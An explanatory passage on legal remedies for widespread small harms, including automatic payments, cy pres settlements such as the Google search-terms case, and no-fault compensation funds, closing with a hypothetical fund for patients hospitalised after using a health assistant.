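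Payroll records make those workers easy to find. When a company's records identify its victims, a court can order payments without requiring anyone to file a claim. The overcharged customers of a grocery app, for example, could receive credits in their accounts. Automatic payment matters because most people ignore claim forms. In a 2019 study of consumer class actions, the FTC found a median claims rate of 9%.

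When records are missing, courts sometimes approve a benefit for a similar group. After a taxi company in Los Angeles overcharged passengers in the 1960s, a settlement required it to lower its fares until it had given the money back. Regular passengers recovered some of their losses, but newcomers who had never overpaid also benefited, and people who had moved away got nothing.

A court may instead send the money to a charity or research group whose work relates to the harm, a practice called cy pres. Google agreed to pay $8.5 million to settle claims that it had shared users' search terms with other websites. The class had about 129 million members, so the roughly $5 million left after fees and costs would have given each member about four cents. The settlement gave that money to six organizations that work on internet privacy. Critics object that the lawyers were paid while their clients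 got nothing. The Supreme Court took the case, *Frank v. Gaos* (2019), but sent it back to the lower courts to consider whether the plaintiffs had standing, without deciding whether such settlements are fair.

Legislatures can also replace lawsuits with a no-fault fund. Since 1988 a federal program has paid people for vaccine injuries. The money comes from a tax on each dose of 75 cents for each disease the vaccine prevents. If a listed injury appears within a set time after vaccination, the program presumes that the vaccine caused it. Another federal program pays a fixed sum, now $100,000, to people who lived downwind of nuclear weapons tests and later developed certain cancers. They do not have to show that radiation caused their cancer. In creating both programs, Congress accepted that some of the money would go to people whom the vaccine or the radiation did not hurt.

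A fund for the health assistant's patients could pay $20,000 to each of the 50,000 who went to the hospital. Charging the developer $1,000 per user would cover the $1 billion cost. But with a flat charge, the developer of a safe assistant would pay as much per user as the developer of a dangerous one. Charging more for products that do more harm would solve this, but someone would have to measure hospital admissions for each product regularly, before any patient had a reason to apply to the fund.
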